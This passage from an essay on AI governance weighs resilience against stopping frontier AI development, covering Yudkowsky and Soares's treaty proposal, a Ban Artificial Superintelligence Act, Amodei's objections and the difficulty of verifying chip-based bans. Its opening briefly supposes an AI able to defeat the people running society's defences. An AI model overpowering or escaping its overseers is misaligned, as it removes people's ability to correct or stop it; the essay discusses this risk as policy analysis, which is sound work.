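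Resilience helps only with failures that leave somebody able to recover. If an AI could defeat the people running the defences, better backups would at most delay it. This possibility is less of a problem for Kapoor and his colleagues than for Yudkowsky, because they expect real-world obstacles to slow AI down. Their case for resilience against cyberattacks and accidents is strong even if they are wrong about that, but resilience can replace control of the most capable systems only if they are right.

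### Stopping

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the fourth conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody is close to being able to align a superintelligent AI, so no list of measures, test or waiting period would make the trial acceptable. They want an international treaty to stop it. Governments would put powerful AI chips under international monitoring and restrict research into more efficient training. The limit for anyone outside the monitoring system could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024. Countries would have to be willing to uphold the treaty by force if necessary.

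Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill along these lines, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation.

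Amodei objects that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. Authoritarian states might build the technology first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. The first reason applies only if some countries stop while others continue, and a treaty that included China would address it. Even if the United States slowed down alone, it might lose less of its lead than many people think. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. If American companies held back their releases, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

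The third point is the real disagreement, and it depends on premise 4 in the argument about critical tries. If weaker systems resemble an advanced AI closely enough, a ban gives up enormous benefits for little in return. Amodei has promised to stop if he ever concludes that AI can't be built safely, but if weaker systems differ too much from an advanced one, he might not get the evidence for that conclusion in time.

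Compliance with a ban would also be hard to measure. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that training a frontier model takes less computing power than outsiders had assumed, which backslashN calls really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. A secret project would be easier to hide, and each improvement in training methods would make it easier still. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to restrict the research as well as the chips, though a new idea is much harder for inspectors to find than a building full of hardware.

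Then somebody would have to decide when to lift the ban. The people who wrote the 1976 guidelines could run an experiment, but here the treaty forbids the experiment that would settle the question. Yudkowsky and Soares put more hope in making people smarter, so that somebody might eventually understand the problem well enough to solve it on the first try.
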